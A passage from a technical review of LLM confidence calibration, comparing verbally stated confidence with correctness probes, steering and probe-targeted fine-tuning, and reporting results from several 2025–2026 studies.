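Knowing the model's overall accuracy in the new domain helps more, because the gap between accuracy and the average probability sets a minimum for the calibration error, as in Shen's bound. But the calibration error can be large even when this gap is zero. Suppose a map gives half of the answers a probability of 0.25 and the other half 0.75, and these probabilities are correct in the old domain. In the new domain, 75 percent of the answers given 0.25 are right, and 25 percent of the answers given 0.75 are right. The average probability and the accuracy are both one half in each domain, but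 every probability in the new domain is off by 50 percentage points.

A change in accuracy between domains is a poor guide to whether a calibration map still works. Afrin and Shihab tested this with eight judges on eight kinds of task, applying each judge's map from one task to every other task, for 448 transfers in total. The correlation between the change in accuracy and a transferred Platt map's effect on the Brier score was 0.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.55. When a different model wrote the answers, the correlation was 0.09.

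They also turned the bound into a statistical test that can prove a map has failed. In simulations with 1,024 labels, the test detected only 13 percent of the failures, so proving that an old map has failed can take far more labels than fitting a new one.

### Repairs and their assumptions

Importance weighting reuses the old labels but gives more weight to old questions that resemble the new ones. Let w(x) be how many times more common an input x is in the new data than in the old. Then

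average loss on new data = average of w(x) · loss on old data

so a map that minimizes the weighted loss on the old answers also minimizes the loss on the new ones. This requires that the same input has the same chance of a right answer in both datasets, and that every kind of new question also occurs among the old ones. If the model and its settings don't change and x is the complete input, the former is a reasonable assumption. Overlap is a bigger problem. Afrin and Shihab estimated the weights from the words in the questions, and their classifier could usually tell old questions from new ones perfectly. After they capped the extreme weights, the rest were almost equal, so weighting changed nothing. In a simulation where the old and new data did overlap, weighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256.

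Adjusting for the base rate works only if nothing else has changed, and it requires the new base rate. This rate can be estimated without labels by adjusting every probability using the current estimate, taking the average of the adjusted probabilities as the next estimate, and repeating. In simulations where only the base rate had changed, adjusting with the estimated rate lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214; using the true rate would have lowered it to 0.173. On real tasks, adjusting with the estimated rate did more harm than good. If a change of wording raises all the scores, the estimated base rate goes up, and the adjustment raises the probabilities even further.

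Separate maps for each style, language or subject, like the clustered Platt curves of Lin and colleagues, can correct errors that go in opposite directions for different groups, as they do for shorthand and slang. But each group needs its own labels. Ten languages with 200 labels each would require 2,000, and an eleventh language would still have no map. Researchers also have to assume that one map fits all the answers within a group.

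A small labeled sample from the new domain needs the weakest assumption, only that it represents the answers on which the map will be used. These are Afrin and Shihab's results for the 448 transfers:

| Map | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling from one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling from one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | −0.052 | 34% |
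| Platt scaling with an estimated base rate | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling from all other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling from 16 new labels | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling from 16 new labels | −0.136 | 12% |

Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling in Shen's tests, where the calibration and test questions came from the same set, but worse when Afrin and Shihab moved it between tasks. Its offset partly reflects the old task's base rate, which may not hold in the new one, and they had only 24 labels per task to fit it. For four stronger judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a Platt map from another task worsened the Brier score in 55 percent of transfers, while one fitted to 16 labels from the new task improved it by 0.118 on average.

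Sixteen labels are too few to produce precise probabilities, since they measure an accuracy near 70 percent only to within about 22 points either way. The raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.414, and the best correction lowered it to 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. Most of the improvement must have come from making confident mistakes less confident.

### Questions whose answers nobody knows

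For some questions, such as whether an unproved conjecture is true, nobody can provide even 16 labels, so the calibration has to come from questions with known answers. A calibrated 0.70 on an open question means that about 70 percent of answers with the same score were right on the questions people could check. Applying that figure to the open question assumes that accuracy rises with the score in the same way on open questions.

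A probe fitted on questions with known answers may be less reliable on open questions. Many of the known answers probably appear in the model's training text, so the probe may partly detect whether the model is recalling something familiar, which is of little use when there is nothing to recall. Open questions may also be harder in ways that affect the scores of right and wrong answers differently.

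All of these repairs need information that researchers lack for open questions. Importance weighting needs known answers to similar questions, the base-rate adjustment needs an accuracy that nobody can measure, and fitting a separate map from scores to probabilities needs labels. Researchers can check whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, but probabilities can add up to 1 and still be wrong.

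They can also test the transfer by treating a dataset with known answers as if it were unlabeled. Doing this with MedMCQA would have shown that a probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 on one medical exam to 0.56 on another. Repeating the test over many datasets shows how often, and how badly, calibration taken from another dataset fails on questions that people can check. Finding out whether it fails as often on the open questions would require their answers.

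Forecasts are an easier case because their outcomes eventually become known. Converting a probe score about next year's election into a probability today requires a calibration map fitted to other questions, but researchers can test that map once the votes are counted.

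## What kind of measurement a stated percentage is

The wording, language and subject of a question can change both a probe's reading and the model's stated confidence. Stated confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. A model writes "70 percent" token by token, like the rest of its reply, and nothing in that process ties the number to how often such answers are right. We can treat the percentage as a measurement with its own scale and errors, and what it measures depends on the prompt.

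### Five ways to ask

Most researchers ask the model for a number from 0 to 100 along with its answer. Models mostly use a few of the 101 values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions from three benchmarks. For each model, the three most common values made up 78 to 92 percent of replies, and no model used more than 28 different values. Gemini stated 100 for 68 percent of the questions and was right on 79 percent of those.

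When a model states only a few distinct confidence values, users have few cut-offs to choose from when rejecting answers. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model used only eight confidence values, and more than half of the values it gave were exactly 95. A user who rejected the least confident 23.6 percent of answers would get 97.9 percent accuracy on the rest. To reach 98 percent, the user would have to reject 39.7 percent, because no cut-off lies in between.

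A model can also express its confidence with a word such as "likely," which someone then has to convert into a number. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) instead assigns each phrase a distribution over probabilities, based for example on a survey of how radiologists understand it. In the paper's illustration, the distribution for "maybe" is centered on 0.5, with half its weight between about 0.33 and 0.67. Such surveys measure how readers understand a word, but a model may use it differently.

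A third method gives the model points for a right answer and a penalty for a wrong one, and lets it decline to answer. Its choice of whether to answer shows only whether it acts as if its chance of being right is above some threshold.

The other two methods average over numbers the model might have written. Researchers can sample several replies and take the mean of their stated confidences. Or they can use the probabilities that the model gives to each digit:

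mean = Σ 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ d · P(units digit = d)

Both sums run over the digits d from 0 to 9. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of writing 95 and a 40 percent chance of writing 80. The exact mean is 89. But many commercial interfaces return probabilities only for the reply that the model actually wrote. If it wrote 95, researchers can see that the tens digit might have been 8, but not that the units digit would then have been 0. The formula therefore uses a units digit of 5 in both cases and gives 54 + 32 + 5 = 91. It also uses only the first two digits, so it would turn 100 into 10 unless researchers handle that case separately.

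Merdjanovska and colleagues tested this weighted mean on four classification datasets. The share of replies at the five most common values fell from 92 percent to 1 percent, but the AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and the ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. The finer scale provided more cut-offs without making the numbers better calibrated. Averaging four sampled replies gave an AUROC of 0.678 but took four times the compute.

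### Which event the number refers to

These methods don't all ask about the same event:

| Method | Event |
|---|---|
| Number or word given with an answer | This answer is right |
| Answer or pass | The answer the model would give is right |
| Mean over newly sampled replies | An answer drawn at random from those the model gives is right |
| Probability-weighted mean, after the model has written its answer | This answer is right |
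| Number given before any attempt | An attempt at this question will succeed |

The third row is easy to misread, because each new reply may contain a different answer. In the earlier example, a model names York as the first UK city of culture seven times out of ten, Glasgow twice and Liverpool once. If it states 85 for York, 60 for Glasgow and 30 for Liverpool, the mean over the ten replies is 74.5. This mean would estimate the model's success rate on the question if each stated number were the true chance that the answer given with it is right. It isn't the model's stated confidence in York or in any other answer. To get a mean for York alone, researchers have to keep that answer fixed and resample only the confidence.

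### Three formats that disagree

If a model had one stable confidence in each answer, asking for it in different formats should at least rank the questions in a similar order. Ghosh and colleagues tested this in a pre-registered study of five small Qwen2.5 models, asking each model for a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea," and a decision to answer or pass. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between every pair of formats, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

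| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.13 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.07 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.25 |

All three fell far short, partly because the numbers hardly varied. Of the 15,000 numeric replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and with so little variation, small random differences can determine the order. The labels had a similar problem in the one base model (a model not trained to follow instructions), which almost always used "certain" or "no idea." A two-way choice also limits how high a correlation can get, but if models pass on a quarter of the questions, a finely graded number that always agreed with the choice would still reach about 0.75.

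Ghosh and colleagues first set each label's confidence to the observed accuracy of the answers that carried it. This was circular, because they then checked the confidence against the same outcomes they had used to set it. They later replaced these values with a fixed number for each label.

The answer-or-pass format provides a more direct check on the numbers. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost 2, and a pass scored 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

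p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−2) = 3p − 2

The average score from answering is positive only when p is above two thirds. At 90 percent, answering earns 0.7 points on average, so a model that maximized its expected score based on its stated confidence would always answer. Yet the models passed on 26.8 percent of the questions for which they stated 90 percent or more, about 3,500 cases.

A model that maximizes its expected score can't hold the same probability in both replies. But these small models may have failed to work out the threshold, in which case their passes are weak evidence of their confidence. Passing may also have been the better choice in many cases, because the models were often wrong. The inconsistency therefore doesn't show which format is closer to the truth.

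Testing a model with several penalties would reveal more than testing it with one. If a wrong answer loses c points, the threshold for answering is c/(1 + c), which is 0.67 for a penalty of 2 and 0.75 for a penalty of 3. A model whose "70 percent" guides its choices should answer when the penalty is 2 and pass when it is 3.

### Stated confidence and output probabilities

In a larger study, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to state their confidence from 0 to 10. They compared these ratings with what they call "internal confidence." On eight classification tasks, this is the probability that the model gives to its chosen option. On two open-ended tasks, it is based on how much five sampled answers differ in meaning. Both measures therefore come from the model's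 outputs rather than from a probe.

On the classification tasks, the correlation across individual questions averaged only 0.135. When the researchers averaged both measures over each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation between those averages was 0.48. Much of that correlation arose because instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, scored higher on both measures than base models. Among instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation between averages was about zero. A correlation between averages also does little to help a user decide whether to trust one answer.

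| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across questions | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between the two measures | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The difference in correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.054), but the increase in ECE is clear. After instruction tuning, the stated numbers and the output probabilities both tend to bunch near the top of their scales, which can produce a weak correlation even when the two are close. Across the study, a wider spread of stated numbers went with a higher correlation but also a larger distance from the output probabilities, so a prompt that produces more varied numbers may still produce badly calibrated ones.

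Irrelevant changes to the prompt also changed the models' stated confidence. Across three models, the average was 8.43 out of 10. It rose to 8.81 when the prompt began with praise, to 8.61 with criticism, and to 8.65 with a pointless remark, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. These additions also lowered the correlation between stated confidence and output probabilities from 0.27 to between 0.13 and 0.18. Asking the models to match their stated confidence to their final-layer probabilities made no significant difference.

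The confidence scores in worked examples also affect the scores that models give. When two examples had the same score, the models' own scores bunched together, and very high example scores pushed them toward 8 to 10. In the open-ended tasks, Zhang and colleagues put random confidence scores next to the example answers, which may have taught models that the score is arbitrary. Even so, ten instruction-tuned models had correlations of 0.15 to 0.59 on TriviaQA, though only −0.02 to 0.25 on questions about a passage of text.

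### When measurement choices decide the comparison

A weak match with output probabilities doesn't prove that stated confidence is at fault, because output probabilities also depend on how researchers measure them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, examined this with five models and four question sets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed. Then they calculated the probability of the answer's tokens after different introductory texts. One text was the bare question, and another was the prompt that had produced the answer and asked for a confidence. These are the averages over the 20 combinations:

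| Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Stated confidence ranks the answers better than token probability in one case and worse in the other, although the answers are identical. Token probability has about the same ECE in both cases, but its average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, so it went from mostly too low to too high. Under either metric, the better score changed in eight of the 20 combinations, counting only changes that the statistical intervals support.

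Most of the shift came from the instruction. Asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, erased stated confidence's lead in AUROC. The marking rule also had an effect. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer, instead of accepting answers that contain it, changed the difference in ECE by 0.18 after the bare question but by only 0.005 after the original prompt. Different ways of estimating ECE changed it by at most 0.027.

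Kim and Kang also gave the models answers to rate, without saying who had written them. On TriviaQA, the models' stated confidence was 0.11 higher for the reference answer than for another accepted form of the same answer. The models' own correct answers matched the reference form far more often than the other form, so stated confidence may partly reflect familiar wording. Stated confidence was only 0.06 higher for a right answer than for a plausible wrong answer from another model. The right answer was rated lower in 22 percent of these pairs, and the two were rated equally in 46 percent.

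Probes need the same care, because the activations for an answer also depend on all the text before it. To compare a probe with a stated confidence, researchers should record the activations in the same run that produced the answer and the number. Kim and Kang found that a calibration map for token probabilities fitted under one of two prompts didn't carry over to the other. A probe's calibration map can fail in a similar way when the wording changes.

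### Evidence that stated confidence is informative

The stated number can still be useful. In Dai and Wang's tests, stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88 across the six models. GPT-5.2 did best, with an ECE of 0.08, even though it gave one of just three values in 85 percent of its replies. A model that stated only 95 or 80 could still separate most right answers from wrong ones if it chose well between them. Dai and Wang's models are much larger than the ones Ghosh and colleagues tested, so the disagreement between formats may be smaller for them.

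Changing the scale can help a little. Every model separated right from wrong answers better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 0.92 to 0.95 on a measure that adjusts for task difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues also used stated confidence to weight votes among 16 sampled replies per question from gpt-4.1-nano. Accuracy was 78 percent with this weighting and 73 percent when every reply counted equally. Some of the gain might come from the prompts, since the prompt for the unweighted replies didn't ask for confidence.

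The strongest case comes from training. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapted the Brier score to the tokens a model uses for its confidence. Let qᵢ be the probability that the model writes i percent, and let y be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss is

Σᵢ qᵢ · (y − i/100)²

Li and colleagues prove that this loss, like the ordinary Brier score, rewards honesty: its expected value is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to the answer's true chance of being right. If that chance is 0.7, always writing 70 gives an expected loss of 0.21. Writing 60 half the time and 80 the other half gives 0.22, even though they average 70, and always writing 95 gives 0.27. Training therefore needs only answers marked right or wrong, with no target confidence for each question.

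Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 examples from HotpotQA, whose questions usually take several steps to answer. They then tested them on new HotpotQA questions and four other datasets:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

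The higher AUROCs show that training did more than rescale the numbers, but the gains were uneven. Qwen's ECE on school mathematics problems stayed at 0.13, and on HotpotQA itself it was still 0.42 after training. The proof concerns the lowest possible loss, which real training may not reach.

When Llama was trained to rate GPT-4o's answers, its ratings had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Llama has no access to GPT-4o's activations, so a well-calibrated confidence statement need not come from a model's knowledge of its own internal state.

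Training a language model on outcomes makes it fairer to compare its stated confidence with a calibrated probe. But the training also changes the model, so researchers have to retrain any probe they fitted to the original.

### What to fix before comparing a "70 percent"

Researchers should settle these choices before they compare a stated percentage with a probe, and report them with the result:

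| Choice | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The event | A number for the question and a probe reading for one answer have different correct values |
| The full prompt, including examples and earlier messages | Praise or example scores can move the number |
| The scale and the meaning of its ends | If 60 means no confidence and 100 means certainty, 70 corresponds to 25 percent |
| One reply or a mean, and how the model samples | The same model might write 80 or 95 where its mean is 89 |
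| The conversion from words to numbers | Values fitted to the test outcomes look calibrated automatically |
| The rule for marking answers | A stricter rule lowers accuracy while the stated number stays the same |
| Replies without a usable number | Dropping them can remove one kind of answer more than others |
| Any fitting to outcomes | A calibrated probe has an unfair advantage over a raw stated number |

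Kim and Kang had to drop about 10 percent of replies in one of their combinations because those replies lacked a stated confidence. Often a long answer had hit the length limit before the model wrote the number. Dropping these replies leaves too many short answers in the sample.

Researchers should also report how often each value occurs. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, only 1,879 of the 15,000 numeric replies were below 90, and those were spread over five models and six question sets. There may be too few replies of "70 percent" from any one model to measure how often the answers given with that confidence are correct.

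## Whether the stated number and the correctness signal share an internal source

Suppose a model states 70 percent confidence in an answer, and a calibrated probe on its activations also gives 0.70. What this match means depends on what researchers trained the probe to predict.

### What a match with each kind of probe shows

Unlike a correctness probe, a stated-confidence probe predicts the number the model will write, and its training labels are the model's own statements.

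A probe can predict a model's stated confidence perfectly without indicating whether its answers are correct. Suppose a model states 90 percent confidence for questions about famous people and 60 percent for all others, but is right half the time in both cases. A stated-confidence probe could predict every number by detecting fame, yet the numbers wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. A match between the probe and the stated number shows only that the model wrote the number its activations predicted. Comparing the two can help find statements distorted by random sampling, but it doesn't test whether the stated confidence is accurate.

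A match with a correctness probe is better evidence, because researchers fitted that probe to outcomes. If the model computes one estimate of its chance of being right and states it, both probes should pick up much the same information, but if the stated number comes mainly from something else, they will often disagree.

### Nearly perpendicular probes

Miao and Ungar compared the two signals in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, using questions from MATH, MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. One prompt asked only for an answer, and another asked only how confident the model was that it could answer correctly. They recorded activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model wrote anything. They then trained one probe to predict the model's success rate over 50 attempts and another to predict its stated confidence. Both probes used ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum by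 least squares with a penalty on large weights.

Both probes worked on new questions, where the test R² (the share of variation a probe accounts for) reached 0.55 for success rate and 0.85 for stated confidence. Miao and Ungar describe the same pattern in all three models, but they give probe figures only for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

They then compared the probes' weight vectors, w and v, using the cosine of the angle between them:

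cosine = w·v / (|w| · |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It was below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but fails to use it when stating its confidence.

### What a cosine can and can't show

Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 activations per layer, and two random vectors with that many entries are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 1/√3584, or 0.017, in magnitude. The measured cosines are therefore close to what unrelated directions would give. However, errors in the probe weights also push a cosine toward zero, so even two success-rate probes trained on separate halves of the questions might have a cosine well below 1. Their cosine would be a useful baseline.

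Perpendicular weights don't guarantee unrelated scores either. Suppose two activations always rise and fall together, and each probe uses only one of them. The weight vectors are at right angles, but the two scores are identical up to scale. The correlation between the scores is

correlation = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. It equals the cosine only if all activations have the same variance and are uncorrelated.

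Two probe directions can both carry information about correctness even when the cosine between them is close to zero. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.007 between a probe for the model's yes-or-no verdict on its own answer and a probe for how reliably the model can answer the question. Yet adding the verdict probe's score to a set of predictors that included this reliability measure raised the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.934 for predicting whether the model's second answer would be right.

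Miao and Ungar addressed part of the problem by comparing groups of directions. After reducing the activations to 200 dimensions, they found the direction that best predicted success rate, removed it, and repeated this until they had ten directions. They did the same for stated confidence. The average angle between the two groups was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with about 79 for random groups.

They also looked for the combinations of directions whose scores were most correlated, which avoids the problem in the two-activation example. The highest correlation at any layer was 0.40, so the scores are only weakly related. Removing all ten success-rate directions left 96 to 99 percent of the R² for stated confidence, and removing the stated-confidence directions left 72 to 96 percent of the R² for success rate. Removing a quantity's own ten directions reduced its R² to about zero, so those directions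 hadn't missed a second copy of the same information.

This is good evidence that the two signals share little linear information in this model, but the outputs alone may already show part of this. If a model's stated confidence is only weakly related to its success rate, accurate probes for the two must also give weakly related scores, however the model stores the information. A model whose stated confidence separates correct from incorrect answers well would be a harder test of the claim that these signals are separate.

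### The reversal when one prompt asks for both

Miao and Ungar also subtracted the average activations for low-confidence cases from those for high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy. When they prompted the model only for its confidence, the cosine similarity between the two differences reached 0.26, at layer 21. When they prompted it for a solution as well, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, at layer 15. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the effort of solving a hard problem inflates the model's confidence.

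The printed prompt, though, puts the confidence rating before the solution, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Written reasoning therefore can't have caused the reversal. The request for a solution may have changed the activations, but so may the prompt's ending. The confidence-only prompt ends with "Confidence:", so its last token directly precedes the number, while the combined prompt ends with instructions for formatting the answer.

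A negative cosine could also arise because the model gave higher confidence ratings to problems it was less likely to solve. The average activations for high-confidence cases would then come mostly from hard problems. Whatever the cause, researchers who ask for a confidence rating and a solution in the same prompt can't assume that the relationship measured with separate prompts still holds.

### Steering the stated number to a probe's target

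Miao and Ungar then changed the stated number by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model writes:

h′ = h + α·v

Here v is the steering vector, scaled to the typical length of the activations at that layer, and α sets its strength. To find v, they gave the model each question with up to eleven versions of the confidence prompt. One version told it to assume it was probably wrong, and another told it to trust its reasoning. For each question, they took the average activations when the model stated high confidence and subtracted the average when it stated low confidence. They then averaged these differences across questions. Because each subtraction compares activations from the same question, v leaves out most of the difference between easy and hard questions.

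Steering changed Mistral's average stated confidence on MATH from 65 percent to 23 percent at α = −0.75 and to 99 percent at α = 0.75. Qwen's average on MMLU changed less, from 67 percent to 62 percent in one direction and 77 percent in the other. Vectors from the base models also changed the stated confidence of instruction-tuned versions, whose unsteered averages were 63 to 88 percent. These results show that the vector can change the stated number, but not that the number would have been accurate if the model had used its internal information properly.

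The calibration method has two stages:

1. The success-rate probe reads the activations at the end of the answer-only prompt. An isotonic map, fitted on validation questions, converts its score into a target probability.
2. In a separate run with the confidence-only prompt, the researchers steer the model with the α that produces that target on average. They find this α from a curve measured on validation questions.

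For example, Llama's average stated confidence on MATH was 55.1 at α = 0.25 and 71.4 at α = 0.50. A straight line between these points gives an α of about 0.48 for a target of 70. The researchers used a smooth curve and a finer grid of α values. For each question, they averaged 50 sampled confidence statements to get the final confidence. They generated the solution in a separate run because steering the confidence in the combined prompt lowered the model's accuracy.

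These are the results on MATH, the only dataset for which they give calibration figures:

| Model | ECE before steering | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

Miao and Ungar describe the improvement as four- to sevenfold, but their figures give factors of 4.0, 10.6 and 3.4. As in the tests of judge models by Radharapu and colleagues, the comparison is uneven, because only the steered statements used a calibration map. The steered number contains no information about accuracy that the probe lacks, apart from whatever remains of the model's original confidence. Someone with access to the activations could print the calibrated probe's output instead.

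### Evidence that the model stores a confidence before anyone asks

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studies where the stated number comes from. The main model was Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned model with 62 layers. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and a request to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain." Activations at a token can't depend on later text, so if those at the line break affect the rating, the model must have computed something relevant to it before the request.

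In an activation patching experiment, researchers replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other cases, which made the model choose the lowest confidence class. They then restored the original activations at a single token and layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3 percent of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the colon just before the rating recovered nearly all the confidence, but only in later layers.

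They also moved line-break activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence case lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Swaps between cases with similar confidence controlled for the disruption that any foreign activations might cause. The effects were largest around layer 26.

A third test blocked attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens to later ones. With a short prompt asking for a digit from 0 to 9, the results were:

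| Blocked path | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| From the question and answer to the final colon | About 10%, the same as in the control |
| From the line break to the final colon, around layers 30 to 36 | About 21% |
| From the answer to the line break, around layers 22 to 28 | About 20% |

These results suggest that the model stores information from the answer at the line break and retrieves it later for the rating. With the longer ten-class prompt, blocking the direct path from the line break to the colon had no effect, perhaps because the information could pass through the tokens in between. Recovery from patching was also low, so the information may take other routes as well. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons before answering, erasing the line-break activations had no specific effect, although patching and swapping them did. Information about the model's confidence was spread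 over the reasoning.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the stored information is just the probability of the answer's tokens. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10 percent of the variation in stated confidence, and the line-break activations explained another 38 percent. The researchers interpret the additional information as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But the 38 percent is variation in the stated number, not in correctness, so anything that raises or lowers the number could contribute to it.

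### Where the two accounts conflict

Miao and Ungar describe stated confidence as a failure to use internal information about accuracy, whereas Kumaran and colleagues describe it as a sophisticated self-evaluation. They measured different things:

| | Miao and Ungar | Kumaran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models behind the main figures | Base Qwen2.5-7B | Instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B |
| Event being rated | The model can solve this question | This answer is right |
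| Place of the activations | End of the prompt, before any answer | After the answer, and just before the rating |
| Stated confidence compared with | Success rate | Token probabilities |

The findings are mostly compatible. A model could compute a confidence early, store it and retrieve it accurately, even if it predicts correctness poorly. The stored confidence could also reflect more than token probabilities without including much of the information that a success-rate probe uses.

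The conflict is over whether the extra information concerns the quality of the answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this on multiple-choice questions with four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Kumaran later showed the model its answer and had it choose between giving that answer to a user and saying "I don't know."

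Kumaran took the stated confidence and removed the part that token probabilities could predict. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.64 for predicting whether the model would withhold its answer, but only 0.49 for predicting whether the answer was right. The remainder therefore seems to reflect whether the model will commit to its answer rather than whether the answer is correct. This supports Miao and Ungar's separation of the two signals and weakens the interpretation that the stored confidence is a richer evaluation of answer quality.

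Kumaran found a similar result in the activations of Gemma 4 31B, using two probes trained at the token right after the answer. The AUROC was about 0.94 for predicting the model's later decision and 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was correct, and the two signals lay in roughly perpendicular directions. Some of the difference in AUROC is unavoidable, because the model makes the decision itself but may have no information about the right answer. Still, the result shows how activations at one token can hold both kinds of information without the two being the same.

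The stated number and the correctness signal aren't completely separate. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 for correctness, so it must share some information with any good correctness probe. Sarfati and colleagues studied an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model whose stated probability discriminated as well as the probe but had an ECE of 0.093, about twice the probe's. The main problem with that model's stated number seems to be its scale rather than missing information.

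Conversations provide another test because a user's reply can change the two signals differently. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a correctness probe on models' first answers and left it unchanged when the user asked again. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell even when its accuracy stayed the same, but the probe's score rose for 79 of the 80 distinct questions that the model got wrong both times. Some of this rise may be regression to the mean, since Tran had trained the probe to give low scores to these same wrong answers. The pattern held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B but not for four other models. It is a reason to check that a correctness probe still predicts correctness later in a conversation before attributing a disagreement to the stated number.

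### Training models to state what a probe reads

Steering has to be repeated for every question. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026) describes probe-targeted fine-tuning, which instead builds the probe's information into the model. A linear probe reads the model's activations, the probe's output becomes a confidence target, and further training teaches the model to write that target. The training uses LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to some of the model's weights and leaves the original weights fixed.

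The experiments cover eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Before training, the probes had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 in seven of them, while the average stated confidence was about 95 to 99 percent. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, training brought the discrimination of the stated confidence to between 91 and 115 percent of the probe's. Above 100 percent, the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the probe did, so the trained model was not merely copying the probe's output.

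The reported expected calibration error of 0.042 was measured after Platt scaling, so the number the model writes would still need a calibration map. At 70 billion parameters, two-stage training closed 66 percent of the gap, but only when the researchers used the probabilities of the possible confidence tokens instead of the written number.

They also patched activations at the token where the model states its confidence and found that this could transfer the effect of training in both directions while leaving 83 percent of answers unchanged. They interpret this as evidence of an original routing problem, in which information about correctness existed but didn't reach the stated number. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different training method, which seems to change mainly how the late layers convert an existing signal into a number.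 But training can also add new information about which questions the model tends to get wrong, so success after training doesn't prove that all the information was there before.

An earlier experiment shows how sensitive the result is to the training examples. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) trained Gemma 3 4B on targets based on how many of ten sampled answers were right. The pre-registered version kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, so nearly all targets were high, and the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When a follow-up that wasn't pre-registered included the other questions, the AUROC rose to 0.774. Training on shuffled targets gave 0.501, so practice with the format can't explain the gain.

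However, the trained model almost always stated either 5 or 95 percent. A model trained this way would almost never say "70 percent," even for answers with a 70 percent chance of being right. The model was right on 22 percent of the answers it gave 5 percent and 77 percent of those it gave 95 percent, for an ECE of about 0.18. Its accuracy on trivia questions also fell from 57 to 50 percent.

### Why agreement stops being an independent check

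Before such training, a disagreement between the probe and the stated number can reveal an error in either one. Let x be the log-odds that an answer is right, given everything we could know about it. Write the probe's reading p and the stated confidence s, also in log-odds, as

p = x + e

s = x + u

where e and u are their errors. The gap between them is s − p = u − e, so a large error in the probe usually produces a large gap, unless the statement has a similar error. If training makes s equal to p, the gap is zero whatever the value of e.

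Suppose a probe assigns a score of 0.90 to a wrong answer because the question is about a familiar topic. A model that hasn't been trained to match the probe might state 60 percent confidence, and the 30-point gap would be a reason to check the answer. If the model had been trained to match the probe, it would state 90 percent, and there would be no gap to prompt a check.

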